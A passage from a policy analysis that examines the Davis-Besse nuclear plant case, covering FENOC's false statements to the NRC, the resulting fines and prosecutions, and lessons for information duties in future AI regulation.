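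David Geisen, an engineering manager, showed NRC staff parts of the inspection videos on 8 November. Allen Hiser, one of the NRC staff, later testified that Geisen skipped sections of the 1996 tape that showed large deposits, and did not play the 2000 tape because it looked even worse. Geisen testified that he showed the whole 1996 tape. When Hiser watched the recordings again in 2002, he saw far more boric acid than FENOC had led him to expect. The NRC could have exposed at least some of the false claims in 2001 by insisting on complete copies and checking them against the letters.

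### Why the plant kept running

The NRC compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002, 47 days after its original deadline. In its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), the NRC said it would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the leak.

False answers only partly explain the delay. GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to close a plant, and that its risk estimate for Davis-Besse was too low. Even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FENOC's finances, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The commissioners rejected most of his findings as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" (Meserve 2003, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*).

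The NRC had also overlooked evidence it already had. During the 2000 shutdown, someone showed its inspector at the plant a picture of rust and boric acid on the head. Inspectors also knew that acid was clogging the plant's air monitors. They did not realize what these signs could mean, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood. Because the agency rated FENOC a good performer, it also inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. So even a complete report would have helped only if it had reached someone who understood it.

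### Which sanctions were for false information

In April 2005, the NRC proposed its $5.45 million fine, the largest it had proposed at the time (NRC 2005, *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations*). FENOC had paid it by January 2006, when the company reached its agreement with prosecutors, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

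| Authority | Amount | Reason | Kind of rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRC | $5 million | Running the reactor with a leak from May 2000 to February 2002 | Set safety level |
| NRC | $220,000 | Failing to clean the head properly and find the source of the acid | Conduct standard |
| NRC | $110,000 | False records of cleaning and inspection in 2000 | Information duty |
| NRC | $120,000 | False and incomplete answers to the bulletin | Information duty |
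| Justice Department | $28 million | False statements to the NRC from September to November 2001 | Information duty |

The $5 million fine shows that regulators can impose an outcome penalty even when no one has been harmed. The plant's technical specifications prohibited any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary. The NRC could fine FENOC for falling short of that level of safety only because someone had foreseen leaks and written a limit.

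Only about 4% of the NRC's fine was directly for false or incomplete information, although NRC (2006) called FENOC's failure to provide complete information central to the matter and said the false answers had also made the leak violation more serious. The agency fined the company for only one day on each of the two information violations. At the daily maximum of $120,000, the fine for the first false answer would have reached about $20 million by the time the plant shut down. The maximum for the leak was about $75 million, but the NRC chose $5 million, partly because the long closure had already cost FENOC so much.

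FENOC paid $28 million in the criminal case, much more than the small fines for its information violations. It admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, and prosecutors agreed not to charge the company if it kept to the agreement until the end of 2006. Of the $28 million, $4.35 million went to community projects and the rest to the Treasury. The company could not deduct any of it from its taxes or recover it from customers.

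The Justice Department said the penalty reflected the revenue FENOC had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. That is a better basis than EPA used for DuPont, when it added nothing for the company's gains. But a penalty equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to be caught. Representative Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, called the $28 million penalty "a slap on the wrist". The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* reports that the parent company's annual income was $878 million, so the penalty equaled only about 12 days of income.

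### The people who signed the reports

Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor. The federal law they used covers anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, so it would probably cover false reports to a federal AI regulator.

| Person | Role | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| David Geisen | Engineering manager who helped prepare the answers | Convicted on three of five counts; four months of home confinement, three years' probation and a $7,500 fine |
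| Andrew Siemaszko | Engineer in charge of cleaning the head in 2000 | Convicted; three years' probation and a $4,500 fine |
| Rodney Cook | Contractor who coordinated the answers | Acquitted |

The Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008) gives the details of Geisen's home confinement. The appeals court upheld his conviction, and on the same day upheld Siemaszko's in *United States v. Siemaszko* (Gibbons, 2010). Four other employees, including the engineer who had inspected the head in 1996, signed deferred prosecution agreements. That engineer had questioned some claims in the first letter but eventually signed its cover sheet, where staff recorded that they had reviewed the letter. These sheets showed prosecutors who had approved each letter.

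Geisen said he had not known that the statements were false. The judge therefore told the jury that it could convict him on the ground of either actual knowledge or deliberate ignorance, which means knowing that a statement is very probably false and choosing not to check. The jury could not convict him for carelessness alone. It did not say which of these grounds it convicted him on.

Because of that uncertainty, the NRC's licensing board could not rely on the jury's verdict to uphold a separate NRC order banning Geisen from the industry for five years. The NRC's rule required actual knowledge. The board set the ban aside in 2009, more than three and a half years after it took effect. The NRC proposed adding deliberate ignorance to its rule but dropped the idea in 2015 because the standard was too subjective to apply easily, according to the agency's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate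 Effectiveness of Orders* (2015).

An AI law should probably cover deliberate ignorance, because otherwise a manager can sign a reassuring report and avoid learning whether it is true. Covering it would still not make a company look for hazards if nobody had to sign anything.

Personal liability can also fall on the wrong people. Siemaszko said that managers had rejected his requests to clean the head, while FirstEnergy said he should have caught the damage, according to Claims Journal. Prosecutors charged no senior executives, although Geisen told investigators that the site's vice-president had been "very upset" when the NRC pressed for an earlier shutdown. Siemaszko's lawyer warned that nuclear workers would be less willing to raise concerns, which is a serious risk if engineers expect to be blamed for problems they report. One remedy is to protect people who disclose a problem and prosecute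 only those who knowingly help conceal it.

Companies can also soften the effect of enforcement on their staff. FENOC had agreed to indemnify Geisen, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2011), so the company may have paid much of his legal bill, though he still had to serve home confinement.

### Whether the information duty worked

The duty to give accurate information let the government punish a near miss heavily. Prosecutors only had to show that employees had lied about something that mattered to the NRC's decision, not that the lining would have burst or even that anyone at FENOC knew about the cavity. A similar offence could apply to an AI developer that lied about its tests, even if the law, like California's, did not require developers to report most near misses.

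This is useful for hazards that nobody has found. FENOC could not have reported a cavity it didn't know about, but it could have admitted that deposits were hiding many of the nozzles. That admission would probably have closed the plant. An AI developer can likewise say which dangers it has not tested for. In the water-plant case, a truthful statement that no test had covered attacks on industrial software might have prompted a regulator to ask for one.

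Despite this duty, the NRC did not learn the truth in time. The reactor ran for 47 days past the NRC's deadline with false assurances on file. Workers then discovered the cavity by chance, when a cracked nozzle moved. Investigators examined the letters only after that, so without the physical inspection there might never have been a case to prosecute. GAO warned the NRC not to rely too heavily on the rule that companies must tell the truth.

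The bulletin still contributed to the discovery, even though FENOC's answers were false. Because the NRC had set a deadline for answering and credibly threatened to close the plant, FENOC shut down about six weeks earlier than it had planned and promised to examine every nozzle.

That threat came from powers that an information duty does not provide. A US nuclear plant needs a licence, must stay within binding technical limits, and has NRC inspectors stationed on site. The NRC can order a plant to close, although by 2004 it had closed only one operating plant this way, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep. It did not let Davis-Besse restart until March 2004 (NRC 2004, *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*), and it continued extra inspections through 2009. FirstEnergy spent about $600 million on repairs and replacement power during the closure, around 18 times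 the penalties. The company would have had to spend some of that anyway, but the prospect of a long closure was probably a stronger reason to look after the reactor than any fine.

The inspectors proved useful again in February 2007, a year after the $28 million agreement. They learned that FENOC had commissioned a report for a dispute with its insurer, and they told their superiors. According to the NRC, the report concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, whereas the company had earlier told the agency that it had taken much longer. The NRC had good reason to be sceptical of the new answer because FENOC had an interest in it. But the agency also needed to know whether the company still stood by its earlier account and the repairs based on it, so it formally demanded an explanation. California has no comparable inspectors at AI companies.
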